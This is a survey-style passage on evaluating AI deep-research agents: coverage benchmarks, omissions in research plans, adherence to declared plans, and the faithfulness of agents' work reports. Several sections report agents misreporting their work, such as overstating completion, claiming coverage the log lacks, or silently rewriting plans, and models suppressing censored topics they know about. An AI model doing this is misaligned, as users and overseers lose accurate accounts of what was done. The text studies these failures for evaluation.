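Expert outlines are scarce outside academic fields. *DRBench Pro* uses Wikipedia's links instead. It starts with 48 articles, two from each of 24 subject areas. Their topics include the Cunard Line, the temperance movement and agile software development. It then follows links outwards for up to three steps, with Claude Opus 4.8 choosing 50 links from the starting article and up to five from each later one. Each tree has about 1,500 articles.

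That is too much for one report, so the model picked three separate sets of ten branches from each tree, which gives 144 cases. Each link became a criterion for checking whether a report states how the two linked subjects are related. There are 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per case, with 10 for the main branches, 50 for the second step and 246 for the third. In the tree for roguelikes, a genre of dungeon-exploring video games, one chain leads from the genre to the 1980 game *Rogue*, then to its rule that dead characters stay dead, and then to copying saved games to get around the rule.

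Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the research question for each case and was told not to name the branches. The developers compared 24 of the questions with 7,385 article titles from their trees and found that the questions revealed only eight titles, none of them a main branch. Agents therefore have to work out most of the directions themselves, as they would with the bus question. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the reports, and a partly satisfied criterion counts as not satisfied.

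### Breadth and depth

The benchmark calculates two scores from the bottom of the tree upwards. A heading with nothing beneath it scores 1 if the report satisfies its criterion and 0 otherwise. For every other heading,

breadth = 0.6 × own criterion + 0.4 × average breadth of the headings directly beneath

depth = 0.25 × own criterion + 0.75 × depth beneath × (1 if the report satisfies the heading's own criterion, 0.75 if not)

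"Depth beneath" is a weighted average in which the deepest heading gets a weight of 1, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on. A report can therefore get a high depth score by following a few chains a long way. The 0.75 at the end of the formula reduces the credit when a report includes a detail but skips the step that leads to it.

For the whole report, breadth is the unweighted average over the main branches, and depth is the same kind of weighted average as before. Overall coverage is their geometric mean, √(breadth × depth), so a low score on either lowers it.

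Suppose a small bus tree has four branches, each with one criterion for its main topic and two for details. Two reports each satisfy six of the 12 criteria.

| Branch | Details | Report A satisfies | Report B satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Batteries, subsidies | Main topic and both details | Main topic and batteries |
| Running the service | Depot charging, staff retraining | Nothing | Main topic and depot charging |
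| Environment | Power generation, air quality | Main topic and both details | Main topic |
| Whether to switch at all | Trolleybuses, cities that reversed the switch | Nothing | Main topic |

Report A's breadth is 50%, the average of two branches that score 1 and two that score 0. In Report B, a branch with its main topic and one detail scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and a branch with only its main topic scores 0.6. The average of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 is 70%.

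For depth, the four branches have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to 1.875. Report A's two complete branches score 1 each, so its depth is (1 + 0.5) / 1.875 = 80%. In Report B, two branches have their main topic and one of its two details. The depth beneath the main topic is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, so each of these branches scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.75. The other two branches have only their main topic and score 0.25 each. Report B's depth is therefore (0.75 + 0.375 + 0.0625 + 0.03125) / 1.875 = 65%.

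| | Criteria satisfied | Breadth | Depth | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 50% | 50% | 80% | 63% |
| Report B | 50% | 70% | 65% | 67% |

Report A leaves out half of the subject, including the depot, but the reports' overall coverage differs by only about 4 points. The share of criteria satisfied doesn't distinguish them, while breadth separates them by 20 points. Breadth is therefore a better starting point for finding omissions, and the names of the empty branches are better still.

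The same pattern occurs in real reports. For a question about the British television and film producer Lew Grade, Perplexity's research agent scored 27% for breadth and 55% for depth, while Grok 4.5 scored 54% for breadth and 30% for depth. Their overall coverage was nearly the same, at 39% and 40%.

### Results

*DRBench Pro* evaluated 16 agents on reports from July and August 2026. The table shows seven of them, in percent:

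| Agent | Overall coverage | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0 | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 53.7 |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.5 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8 | 43.1 | 54.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.1 | 40.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.5 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 35.2 | 29.3 | 43.4 |

All 16 agents scored higher for depth than for breadth. The depth formula gives the most weight to each report's best branches, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the agents tend to explore topics more deeply than broadly.

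Claude Opus 5's breadth score of 53% doesn't show how many branches it missed, because the score also depends on how fully it covered each one. In a branch with all three levels, the main criterion contributes 60% of the breadth score, the second level 24% and the third 16%. A report could score 53% by satisfying only the main criterion in nearly nine of the ten branches, which would leave no serious gaps at the top of the tree. Another could score 50% by covering five branches completely and ignoring the other five.

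A simpler measure is the share of branches in which a report satisfies at least one criterion. The developers tried it and found it worse for ranking agents, because it left 26% of report pairs tied and agreed less with experts' ratings of breadth. But it directly reflects how many branches a report misses entirely, so it would be more useful for finding omissions.

### How well the scores hold up

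The model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, largely agreed with people. On 3,695 verdicts from 12 reports, its F1 score against human labels was 0.89, averaged over the two possible verdicts. This supports the judge's decisions on whether a report includes a given fact, but doesn't show that the question called for that fact.

Three experts also rated the breadth, depth and overall quality of each of 72 reports from 1 to 10. Overall coverage ranked the reports much as the experts did, with an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for the plain share of criteria satisfied. This is good evidence that using the tree is better than counting criteria. But the experts rated whole reports, so we can't tell from the correlation whether any particular missing branch was core.

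The rankings also barely changed when the developers altered the weights in the formulas. The correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.997 for breadth and 0.976 for depth. However, all these tests used the same trees, so they can't show whether the rankings would change with a different map of the subject.

In a smaller test that did change the map, the developers had another model, Kimi K2.6, build new trees, questions and criteria, and tested four agents on ten cases. Claude Opus 5's overall coverage fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and the other three agents' scores fell by between 12 and 18 points. The order of the four stayed the same, but Claude's lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. A Claude model had built the original benchmark, which may have helped Claude a little. More importantly, an agent's coverage score depends heavily on which model builds the map and writes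 the question.

### From a low score to a planning omission

Human outlines vary a lot too. The two people who organised the same papers for Zhang and colleagues scored only 23% for agreement on the grouping, where random grouping averages 0 and identical grouping scores 100%. Current models scored 36% for agreement with the experts. A plan can therefore differ from one expert's outline about as much as another competent person's would. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that scoring a survey against a single human one rewards similarity to that survey instead of quality.

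The wording of a question can also justify leaving things out. The *DRBench Pro* question about the temperance movement asks for an account of how the movement spread and changed "without simply listing every organization or figure involved". But the report is scored against hundreds of specific facts, so an agent that follows the instructions by explaining a few developments well will still lose marks. On this question, o3 Deep Research and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar breadth scores, 32% and 35%, but emphasised different branches. At least some of those differences probably reflect reasonable narrowing.

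Many of the missed criteria are minor. For example, o3's report on roguelikes didn't mention that games can generate large worlds from preset numbers called seeds, a point the developers describe as optional.

The amount of research and writing also matters. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45% overall on 24 cases when it made about 10 searches per question, and 57% in a different research system that made about 134. Qwen3.8 Max fell from 49% to 43% when the developers asked for reports of about 1,200 words. An agent might have thought of the missing branches but lacked the searches or space to cover them. Length alone doesn't explain the ranking, though, since Grok 4.5 came second with reports averaging about 1,700 words and Perplexity came sixth with about 9,000.

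Finally, the benchmark scores reports, so its scores also reflect losses after planning. In the test where Qwen3.8 Max kept about two-thirds of what it had retrieved, the seven models' reports together lost 47% of the criteria that the retrieved pages had fully covered. Depending on the model, reports kept 66% to 90% of these criteria at the main branches of the tree, but only 16% to 46% at the third step. A missing main branch is therefore better evidence of an early failure than a missing detail is.

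The same test suggests that most of the missing breadth is lost before the writing stage. The retrieved pages scored 43% to 55% for breadth, and the reports 30% to 46%. For each of the seven models, between 71% and 91% of the breadth missing from the reports was already missing from the pages. The test doesn't show how much of this was due to poor planning, because some searches may have failed. The setup also required every model to start with exactly three parts, allowed at most one more, and limited each part to three Wikipedia searches.

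Comparing the plan with the outline avoids the losses that come later. The reviewer still has to allow for the outline author's choices, most easily by using two or three outlines from different kinds of source. For the buses, these might be a transport agency's report, a depot engineer's outline and the relevant Wikipedia articles. If only one of them has "whether to switch at all" as a branch, the reviewer should check whether the others include its questions under different headings. If the plan doesn't cover those questions anywhere, and an answer could change the city's decision, the agent has probably skipped a core subquestion.

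## Whether hard or inconvenient parts are dropped more often

The bus plan left out the cities that reversed the switch, a subject that could embarrass a council that has already announced new electric buses. It also left out the depot's grid connection, which is harder to research than the price of a bus. If agents tend to drop subquestions like these, their plans will have the most gaps where the city most needs research.

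No published study seems to have tested whether research plans omit hard or inconvenient subquestions more often than others. The closest evidence comes from instruction-following tests, finished reports and models that avoid political topics. A low coverage score can't show that an agent avoided anything, because a subquestion might be missing for at least four reasons.

### Four explanations for the same gap

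The model may lack the information that some cities reversed the switch, or that their experience matters. It may have this information but be limited to five subquestions. Its training may have rewarded plans that lead to answers, so that it chooses questions with plenty of sources over ones that might lead nowhere. Or it may avoid the topic, perhaps because its training discouraged criticism of a government or company.

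| Explanation | What an evaluator would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model doesn't rate the item as important even when someone asks about it directly |
| Length limit | The plan is at or near its maximum length, and the item appears when the limit is lifted |
| Training that rewards answerable plans | The agent drops questions with few sources, sensitive or not, even when it has room for them |
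| Avoidance | The agent drops sensitive questions more often than equally important, equally well-documented ones |

The explanations can overlap. A sensitive question may have few sources because a government suppresses them, and avoidance can also come from training.

### Prompts that keep plans short

Some developers themselves limit the length of plans. Luo, Wu and Feng (2026), in *D²PLAN*, tell their planner that a reasonable number of subquestions is "between 2 and 5". Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EMIR²*, first have their system decide whether to split the question at all, with the instruction "When uncertain, do not decompose." If it does split the question, they ask for two to four subquestions.

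The bus list has ten items, six of them core. If each planned subquestion covers one item, a plan with five subquestions must miss at least one core item, and a plan with four must miss at least two, however much the model knows about buses.

Both systems handle narrower tasks than open research. *D²PLAN* answers factual questions that require linking several facts, and *EMIR²* searches records of past conversations. A few subquestions are often enough for these tasks, but a developer who reused either prompt for open questions would get plans that leave out needed subquestions.

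The same prompt can also affect models differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced a small controller model, Qwen3.5-9B, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of questions the controller split rose from 14.5% to 42.6% in one group. An evaluator therefore has to measure how much a prompt restricts a particular model, because the wording alone doesn't show it.

Another kind of prompt limits the planner to what the model already knows. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instructs its planner to split the question "based purely on your own knowledge", before any search. The prompt sets no maximum number of subquestions, but the first plan will lack any that the model doesn't produce from its own knowledge. A separate search agent can add subquestions later, which should fill some of these gaps.

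Training rewards the planner in this system for the accuracy of a preliminary answer that it writes from memory, so a subquestion it can't answer from memory does little to raise its reward. This incentive could lead a planner to favour subquestions it can already answer, although Chen and colleagues don't test whether it does.

### What happens as tasks get harder

*LogicIF* (2025) tested eight models on instructions with complicated logic, sorted into ten levels of complexity. As complexity rose, models left out required elements much more often, but they rarely carried out steps in the wrong order at any level.

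*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) tested seven models on applying a list of rules while writing, and found that they generally followed a rule less reliably the later it came in the list. This suggests a limit on how much a model can handle at once, since a rule's position has nothing to do with whether its content is unwelcome. A planner with many subquestions might lose some for the same reason.

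In both tests, however, the model receives every requirement in writing, while a planner has to think of the subquestions itself. *D²PLAN* tests something closer to planning, but its results are harder to interpret. Its system's relative advantage over Search-R1, which has no explicit plan, grew from 19.2% on simpler questions to 58.3% on harder ones. Planning may matter more for complex questions, but *D²PLAN* also filters out irrelevant search results, which could account for part of the difference.

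There is even less evidence on whether agents skip subquestions with few sources more often. An evaluator would have to record how well documented each item on a reference list is, and none of the benchmarks described so far reports coverage this way. The agents' weaker scores on implicit requirements don't answer the question either, because an unstated requirement can be easy to research and uncontroversial.

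### What models leave out on sensitive topics

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) studied political sensitivity more directly, though in answers rather than plans. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, they asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures. They separated open refusals from silent omissions, much as we separate declared exclusions from planning omissions.

One study used agreement between models to decide what an answer should include. For example, if at least 80% of the models linked a person to a particular crime, a description that didn't mention it counted as an omission. GPT-4o had at least one such omission for 9% of the 310 people in one group of developed countries. An evaluator could compare research plans in the same way, but this method can't detect a subquestion that nearly every model omits.

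Omission rates varied with where the person was born, particularly for people born in China. But the models agreed on a relevant point about crimes for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures, so one person changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Three models with high omission rates, Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT, also wrote shorter answers on average. Noels and colleagues didn't control for length, so some of the omissions that look like censorship may only reflect shorter answers.

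Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 20 neutral topics and 646 sensitive topics from an archive of articles censored in China. For 72 of the sensitive topics, or about 11%, the answer contained none of the topic's keywords even though the reasoning did. This happened for none of the neutral topics.

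With a comparison group of only 20, no such answers would appear about 9% of the time even if neutral topics had the same 11% rate. The broader comparison is more convincing because answers on sensitive topics generally kept a smaller share of the keywords, and the difference was statistically significant.

The keywords also came from the prompts, so finding them in the reasoning shows only that the model had identified the topic. To look for missing content, Qiu and colleagues gave the reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and had it write an answer. For 52 of the topics about specific events, the word "transparency" appeared in that answer but not in the original one. This comes closer to showing that the original answer left out something in the reasoning, although two models would word their answers differently on any topic.

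The best evidence against ignorance as the explanation for omissions comes from Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They used answers from a model that doesn't censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests to write a reference list of more than 1,500 facts for 90 questions on such topics. They then checked whether two Qwen3 models mentioned, left out or contradicted each fact.

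With ten answers to each question pooled, the smaller model correctly supplied 26% of the facts before it was trained on general examples of honesty and 73% afterward. The examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the model must already have contained many of the facts it had failed to give.

Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and chose ones that the larger Qwen3 model answered badly, so the 26% is not a typical rate. The other 74% includes facts that the model contradicted as well as ones it left out. They also didn't run a matching set of neutral questions, so we can't tell how much the same training would have improved ordinary answers.

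An agent built on such a model might leave the same topics out of its research plans, but these studies don't test that. They also don't test whether an agent asks fewer awkward questions about commercially sensitive topics, such as its own developer.

### When the model isn't what removed the text

Part of an answer can also be lost after the model has started to write it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent running on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, that received harmless requests about politically sensitive news and research. The agent could search for the material, but the model provider's service repeatedly cut off its replies with an "unknown error".

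In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), only 95 of 37,500 queries returned errors. About 71% of the errors concerned the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and all of these came from two Mistral models. Ordinary overload is an unlikely cause, because the researchers had sent the queries in smaller batches and retried failures up to five times. An evaluator should check for errors like these before treating a short or incomplete plan as the model's own choice.

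### Parts that contradict the user

A subquestion can be inconvenient because its answer might contradict the user. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave research agents 168 debate questions and counted a report as one-sided if it didn't include both supporting and opposing statements. The share of one-sided reports ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5's research mode to 94.8% for Copilot's. GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain their one-sidedness.

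But many of the questions were leading, such as one about why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. In the paper, GPT-5 also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, so it seems to have followed the user's framing rather than avoided a particular view. If a city asks "Why should we switch to electric buses?", the agent's plan may therefore leave out cities that reversed the switch, even if the agent would have included them for a neutral question.

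An agent can also favour evidence for an answer it already has in mind. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this with a version of a classic psychology task in which people guess a hidden rule and tend to test only examples that fit their guess. In real research, early findings influence later searches. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) notes that a report's citations can all be accurate even though the evidence behind them is unrepresentative.

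Instructions can change this behaviour. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that received a suggested answer before searching a balanced set of pages. When a Qwen model was told to look for evidence against the leading answer, it opened such evidence 22.5 percentage points more often and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. But MiniMax opened 7.0 points more and became 10.5 points less accurate, so the instruction isn't a reliable fix. The study also can't distinguish a preference for confirming evidence from trust in the user or a tendency to please them.

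### A test that could separate the explanations

Suppose an evaluator collects 500 reference items from many research questions. People who haven't seen the agent's plans label each item as hard or easy to research, and as core or optional. All the results here are invented:

| | Hard items dropped | Easy items dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 15 of 50 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Optional | 75 of 150 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
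| **All** | **90 of 200 (45%)** | **75 of 300 (25%)** |

The agent drops hard items 20 percentage points more often than easy ones. But most of the hard items are optional and most of the easy ones are core, so some of the difference comes from the agent sensibly prioritizing core items. The gap is 10 points among core items and 15 among optional ones. Only 50 of the core items are hard, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance, and a real test would need more of them.

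The evaluator then lifts the length limit and has the agent plan again. It's best to ask explicitly for as many subquestions as the answer needs, because removing a restriction may not be enough. When Fox and colleagues deleted the line "omissions are NOT errors" from a judge's prompt, the judge flagged slightly fewer omissions, 13.1% instead of 16.4%. It flagged more only when they told it to report omissions.

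If 6 of the 15 missing hard core items now appear, the limit probably explains why most of those 6 were missing. The evaluator should also repeat the original test several times, since some items will appear in some runs and not others by chance.

For the nine items still missing, the evaluator asks the same model, in a new conversation, how important each one is to the broad question. The list should include some irrelevant items, in case the model calls everything essential. The wording also matters. One of the models that Casademunt and colleagues tested was poor at admitting to its own false answers but much better at judging them when the prompt presented them as another model's work. The evaluator could present the plan as another agent's and ask about the missing item.

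If the model rates seven of the nine omitted subquestions as essential, it didn't leave those seven out through ignorance. The other two omissions may reflect ignorance or a reasonable disagreement about which subquestions are core.

To distinguish avoidance from a preference for answerable questions, the evaluator needs pairs of questions that differ only in sensitivity. For the buses, one pair might ask about safety recalls at two manufacturers with equally good public records, one of which is a major investor in the agent's developer. If the agent regularly leaves out only the question about the investor, avoidance becomes more likely. If it drops poorly documented questions about both manufacturers, a preference for answerable questions learned in training fits better. A developer could test that explanation further by comparing plans from before and after the relevant training.

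### Why this still wouldn't show intent

Recognising that a question matters is easier than thinking of it. The students who saw a fault tree without an ignition branch gave ignition faults too little weight, though they would surely have agreed that such faults stop cars. The seven items could be missing from the agent's plan for a similar reason. Fox and colleagues found that models also overlook omissions in clinical notes, where hiding them would serve no apparent purpose.

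Consistent avoidance of a sensitive topic would be more suspicious, but it could still be a habit learned in training. Casademunt and colleagues found that training on ordinary chat examples also made the censored models more truthful, perhaps because it partly undid their censorship training. Noels and colleagues say intent is often impossible to assess from outside, and they use "censorship" without implying that an omission is deliberate.

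Planning notes could be stronger evidence if they showed the agent raising a subquestion, calling it essential, and then dropping it for a reason it hid from the user.

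## Whether the stated plan matches the work and the report

A subquestion can be in the plan and still go unanswered. The bus plan lists subsidies, but the agent might never search for them, or might write that it has reviewed the funding options when it hasn't. An evaluator can check by comparing the plan as it stood before the research began, the execution record and the final report.

The evaluator should save the plan before the first search, because agents often change it later. The record of the agent's work should be the software's log, not the agent's own summary, which can leave out most of what it did. *DAGent* (2026), a research system that splits a question into linked tasks, requires the agent to list the key steps it took on each task. It also stores the original transcript, which is better evidence.

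### Following one subquestion through a run

The table shows what an evaluator might find for subsidies in six invented runs. The last row shows depot charging for comparison.

| Saved plan | Execution record | Final report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | Searches find a national grant scheme | Describes the scheme | The documents match |
| Subsidies | No searches | No mention | The agent silently dropped a step |
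| Subsidies | Searches find the scheme | No mention | The agent lost a finding while writing |
| Subsidies | Two searches find nothing useful | States that two searches found nothing | The agent failed and disclosed it |
| Subsidies | No searches | States that no suitable funding exists | The agent claimed coverage that the record lacks |
| Subsidies, but a later version omits them | No searches | Presents the other five items as the whole plan | The agent rewrote the plan to fit |
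| No depot charging | No searches | No mention | Planning omission |

The false statement that no funding exists probably does the most harm, because it gives the council a reason to stop looking. If the report had left out the funding question without saying so, the council could still have wondered about grants.

An evaluator who had only two of the documents would confuse some of these runs. Without the plan, they couldn't distinguish the question about subsidies, which the agent silently dropped, from the one about depot charging, which it never planned to study. They also need the record to tell whether the agent looked for funding and found none or made up the result.

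Depot charging is missing from all three documents, so finding that gap still takes a reference list.

The meaning of a planned item can also change during the work. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) gives an example from The AI Scientist, a system that does research and writes papers about it. The task was to make neural network training more energy-efficient, but the final manuscript reported "improved training efficiency" and used accuracy as its main evidence. A reviewer who checks only whether the methods match the results would miss this change. Similarly, the bus agent could plan to study lifetime cost, look up only purchase prices, and report them under the heading "cost". The evaluator should therefore check whether the report answers the planned question, even when the heading matches.

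### Revised plans and rewritten plans

A good agent sometimes changes its plan. If it finds that regional grants have replaced the national scheme, it should look into the regional ones. The system in *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) reviews its plan after each search and updates it when necessary. The model that writes the report then receives the current plan and the accumulated research. Its report will tend to match that plan, even if the agent dropped a subquestion from an earlier version. A match between the latest plan and the report is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed its original plan.

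*RIDAR* (2026), a system for monitoring autonomous research agents, requires its monitor to judge each piece of work by the purpose the agent stated at the start, whatever the agent writes about it later. Applying this rule to research plans means saving every version with the time of each change.

The evaluator can then see when the agent removed subsidies from the plan and what it had done just before. If the agent removed them right after reading that the city was ineligible, it probably had a good reason to replan. If it removed them just before writing the report, without having searched for them or given a reason, it probably changed the plan to match the work it had done. In both cases the agent should tell the user about the change, since the user may have approved a plan that included subsidies.

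The first version of the plan shows which steps the agent dropped, and later versions show which subquestions it added.

Some agents never write a separate plan. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that search agents trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, plan implicitly as they reason. An evaluator could infer a plan from the agent's searches, but it would necessarily match those searches and so couldn't reveal a skipped step.

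### How often agents follow a declared plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared plans with execution records in September 2026. They tested three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, under three conditions:

1. **No plan.** The model chooses one action at a time in response to the latest result.
2. **Plan as text.** The model writes a plan and keeps it in view while working in the same step-by-step way, but nothing forces it to follow the plan.
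3. **Enforced plan.** Software designed for that type of plan controls the order of the steps.

The main check applies to the plan-as-text condition. A rule-based program removes any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action, then tries to match each remaining step to an action in the record. The run passes only if every step the program can check has a match and the matches are in the planned order. The record can include extra actions between the matched ones.

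In one household task, for example, the model planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. Having to visit two countertops to find the mug didn't count against the model, but skipping the cleaning would have.

The next table gives the share of runs that passed, with the range across the three models. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena consist of tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of software repairs.

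| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Oota and colleagues summarise the results for the first three benchmarks as 22–45%. That range fits eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but Gemma followed its plan in only 12% of software repairs. The WebArena figures are less certain because the paper's text, which gives a range of about 66–69% and shorter average plans, disagrees with its table.

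Longer plans failed more often, partly because a run counts as a failure if the agent misses even one step. If an agent had an 85% chance of carrying out each step, it would complete 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans. The decline in household tasks was steeper, so longer plans probably caused other difficulties too.

Plans that grouped steps under subgoals did especially badly. In household tasks, the models preserved 1% to 11% of them. These plans are the closest in form to a tree of subquestions, but they were also much longer than the others, and one model wrote only a few.

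People also find this judgment difficult. Two annotators judged whether the model had kept to its plan in each of 100 household runs, and they agreed on 71% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35. The program's agreement with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, even for simple tasks such as cleaning a mug.

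### What order can and can't tell an evaluator

None of the four benchmarks involves writing a research report, and order matters less in research. An agent can study subsidies before or after air quality without harming either. It can also have a good reason to change the planned order, such as checking the depot's grid connection early because a source describes it as the main obstacle. A strict order check would fail the agent for either change, even if it researched everything it had planned.

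The share of planned steps that the agent completes is more useful for finding dropped subquestions, but a high average can still include many runs that miss a step. When Oota and colleagues made models follow a fixed plan in household tasks, the models completed 86–93% of the steps on average but finished the whole plan in only 54–73% of the tasks.

Enforcing the order of the steps didn't guarantee that the models finished their plans. Each task had a limit of 24 actions, and some plans were too long for it. In software repairs, DeepSeek's plans with subgoals averaged nearly 14 steps, and it completed about two. A research agent with many subquestions and few searches could likewise run out of searches before reaching every subquestion, without having decided to skip any.

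All three models completed 100% of their steps in the household tasks when they could revise the rest of the plan after each step. This result probably doesn't rule out dropped steps, because the measure counts only steps that are still needed, so a step the model removes while replanning may not lower the score.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) checks completion with a model judge that compares the record with each step of the plan. The judge counts a skipped step as a failure even if the final answer is good. In one example, an agent planned to start by locating the official 2023 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but skipped that step. Oota and colleagues use a similar judge, but tell it not to penalise an agent for steps that a valid revision has replaced. For research agents, it makes sense to report completion of the original plan and the revised plan separately.

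Following the plan sometimes helped a great deal. DeepSeek succeeded in 44% of household tasks without a plan, 48% with a plan as text, and 84% when software enforced a plan with subgoals. But on Mind2Web, it scored 5.8% with no plan and 5.7% with the best type of enforced plan. An evaluator should therefore investigate a departure from the plan, but not take it as proof of worse work.

The study gives another reason not to rely on reading a plan by itself. A model judge rated household plans from 0 to 3, partly on whether necessary subtasks were missing, without seeing the runs. The ratings correlated only weakly with success, at 0.18 or less. Most of the average ratings were above 2.4, which left little variation to correlate with success.

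### Tracing findings into the report and back

*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the developer MiroMind, compares the execution record with the report. A model first divides the record into small steps, such as searching, inspecting a source or revising the plan, and extracts the key findings. It then compares these with the key findings in the report in two directions:

- **Process to report:** did the important findings from the research reach the report?
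- **Report to process:** does the research support the report's main conclusions?

The benchmark has 100 tasks, 70 of which use only text. On those 70, the 13 systems scored between 60 and 87 out of 100 from process to report, and between 37 and 63 from report to process. The table shows seven of the systems and a separate score for how broadly each one searched.

| System | Process to report | Report to process | Search breadth |
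|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 87.0 | 63.3 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI | 83.6 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.0 | 47.1 | 79.1 |
| Grok | 74.6 | 42.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.9 | 50.6 | 75.4 |
| Doubao | 65.7 | 36.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 59.6 | 39.7 | 74.4 |

A low score from process to report means that the agent left findings out of its report. For example, the score would fall if the agent found a grant scheme for electric buses and didn't mention it. Qwen seems to have had this problem more than the others, since it searched about as broadly as MiroThinker-H1 but did worst on this score. Some of the omitted findings may not have deserved space, although the check is meant to look only at major ones.

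A low score from report to process means that the report contains conclusions the record doesn't support. For example, the agent might have written that grants cover a third of the price of a bus when its research contains no such figure. All 13 systems scored 20 to 34 points lower in this direction than in the reverse direction.

*MiroEval* suggests three possible sources for the unsupported material: reasoning that the agent didn't write down, hallucination (false content that a model generates), and steps missing from the log. A good report should draw conclusions that no single source states. For example, the bus agent might combine fuel prices and grants to estimate when an electric bus pays for itself. An evaluator can accept that estimate if the record contains the figures behind it, but a model judge that searches the record for the estimate itself may not find it.

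Neither direction shows whether the agent carried out its plan. If it planned to study subsidies but never searched for them and left them out of the report, both scores could be perfect, because the report would omit no finding about subsidies and draw no unsupported conclusion about them. Grok had the lowest search breadth of the 13 systems but scored 74.6 from process to report, so an agent can report fairly faithfully on a narrow investigation.

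The breadth score can help because it rates whether the agent explored enough relevant subtopics. But the description of the method mentions no independent list of subtopics for the judge to check, so the judge may miss the same subquestions the agent did. An evaluator can address this by adding the saved plan and a reference list to the comparison.

### How far to trust the MiroEval scores

The ranking calls for some caution because MiroMind made the highest-ranked system, MiroThinker-H1, and half of the 70 text questions are based on patterns in queries from tests of MiroMind's own research system. On that half, MiroThinker-H1 beat OpenAI's agent by 74.3 to 71.0 on the overall process score, which combines the quality of the research with its match to the report. Both scored 75.1 on the other half, which a model generated from current web trends. MiroThinker-H1 may therefore have benefited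 from familiar kinds of questions, though 35 questions are too few to be sure.

Other checks support the general ranking. When MiroMind replaced its GPT judge with a Gemini model, the order of the systems didn't change. Five experts ranked ten of the systems on five questions, and their top three matched the benchmark's.

The size of the scores is less reliable, so they are better suited to comparing systems than to estimating how much of a particular report lacks support. The Gemini judge raised the systems' overall scores, which include writing quality and factual accuracy, by 13 to 17 points. MiroThinker-H1's 63.3 should therefore not be read as the percentage of its findings that had support in the record.

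### When agents describe their own work

Many users never read the execution record and rely on the agent's account of what it did. The best evidence on whether these accounts are accurate comes from programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports with the preceding conversations and tool records. Of these reports, 162 (37%) had at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work, and 100 of those had more than one.

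Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, an agent had to replace text fields for domain names with a dropdown menu. It updated one form, checked that the software still built, and reported "All changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still used text fields.

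A research agent could read about one national subsidy scheme and report that it had reviewed all available funding. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent had searched for subsidies would find real searches in the record and accept the claim. It's better to check whether the record supports the full scope of the claim, including which levels of government and which years it covers.

Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that does this kind of comparison for code. It picks out each checkable claim in a report, compares it with the record, and returns the evidence for its verdict. They compared it with a simple request to the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims. The test used 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

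| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Flagged claims that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

The improvement fits Fox and colleagues' finding that judges do better when they must give a verdict on each item. But FaithDetector also had guidance based on the common types of false claim, and the test doesn't show how much each part helped. The same research team created the detector and the labels, so the two may share some mistakes.

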